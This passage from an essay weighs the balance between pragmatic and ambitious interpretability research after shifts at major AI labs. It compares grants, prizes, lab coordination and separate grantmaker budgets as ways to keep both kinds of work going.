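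### The 2025 advice after Anthropic's change

Google DeepMind's team ended its call for more pragmatic work by looking forward to a time when the approach would no longer be neglected. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also moved towards work with nearer-term benefits. If this raised the pragmatic share of the field from 43% to as much as 50%, the advice should change for only a few people.

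According to the formula, the next researcher should be pragmatic as long as a/b is greater than √(x/(1 − x)). That threshold rose from 0.87 to 1 as x rose from 43% to 50%. Only people who think pragmatic work is slightly less valuable than ambitious work, with a ratio between 0.87 and 1, would have agreed with the advice to do pragmatic work in 2025 and should reject it now. Someone who thinks pragmatic work is twice as valuable as ambitious work should still recommend it, and someone who values the two equally no longer has a reason to prefer either.

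The values may also have changed. The incidents of 2026 and the decline of written reasoning both make white-box tools that work soon more valuable. Cammarata claims that neurons are mostly readable, even in models with trillions of parameters, which would make ambitious work easier if it holds up. But readable neurons are not yet a full explanation, so b has probably risen by less than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

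The argument from researchers' tastes has weakened more clearly. In 2025 it was reasonable to worry that researchers would follow their curiosity unless someone urged them to be practical. Since then, two of the best-known teams have shifted toward practical work, and release deadlines and incidents give labs their own reasons to continue it. Students who admire those teams will hear the case for pragmatism without more campaigning. But Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's work shows that ambitious ideas still have powerful admirers.

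The case for a general call for more pragmatism is therefore weaker than it was. It remains good advice for newcomers who have no strong preference and think pragmatic work is clearly more valuable. The strongest reason to hesitate before making that call more widely is that the shift to pragmatic work was concentrated in companies with frontier models. When a researcher doing ambitious work leaves a university, another with similar equipment can take over, but if the labs' own teams stop, few people can do such work on unreleased models.

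### Ways to keep a mixture

A funder that wants ambitious work to continue could reserve part of its budget for it. Suppose the field were drifting towards 95% pragmatic work, and reserved grants kept the figure at 80%. If a and b are both 2, this would raise the field's output from 85% to 95% of the best possible. If b is only 0.5, output would fall from nearly 100% to 98%. A funder that doesn't know b would therefore be risking a loss of about 2 percentage points for a possible gain of 10.

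One reader of Gao's essay proposed a project that would suit such money, a new lab that would fully explain a one-layer model before moving on to models with two layers and then four. A five-year grant would let the lab do this without having to look for a practical use every few months. But reserved money also protects projects that have stopped making progress. The funder could therefore check each year whether the lab's explanations pass stricter tests than before, and end the grant if they don't. It would not require that anyone had used the explanations.

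Prizes would pay only for success, and Gao's strict tests could serve as the rules. A prize for the first circuit to pass a harder test would reward the kind of paper he says nobody wants to write. But prizes are a poor way to fund a long project. A team of four that costs $200,000 per person per year would spend $2.4 million over three years. With a 20% chance of winning, it would need a $12 million prize to break even on average, and it would still need funding in the meantime. A prize makes more sense for shorter work by people who already have salaries, such as a university group that retests a published circuit.

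Labs could also coordinate. Suppose two labs have equally large teams, each team can follow only one approach, and a is 2 and b is 1. If both teams do pragmatic work, their combined output is 2. If one does ambitious work instead, it is 2.12. The gain is small, and each lab would rather have the other give up its practical tools. In 2025, another reader welcomed the complementary approaches of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and said everyone would benefit if both kept publishing. Gao replied that the essay was only his personal opinion. The labs seem to have arrived at that division separately, and nothing obliges them to keep it.

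Even without an agreement, labs could tell one another and the public when they drop a line of research, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. Funders and universities could then decide whether to take it over. To do so, they would need the data and code and, for some projects, access that only the lab can give.

Deliberately diversifying the people who choose projects may be easier. Suppose three grantmakers score an ambitious proposal to reverse-engineer a network 9, 3 and 3 out of 10, and each gives a safe proposal for a new probe a 6. If the funder averages their scores, the probe wins 6 to 5. If each grantmaker has a separate budget, the one who gave the 9 can fund the ambitious project. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, made a similar point about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He compared it to a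 metal detector that is very good at finding some metals, and wanted other people to use different detectors.

Separate budgets will let through some bad ideas, as any looser approval process does, but they don't require anyone to settle the value of a or b first. Ngo suggested an even easier step in 2023. He thought many people had chosen interpretability because they saw no equally promising alternative, so anyone who wanted them to work on something else should explain clearly why it was worth doing.
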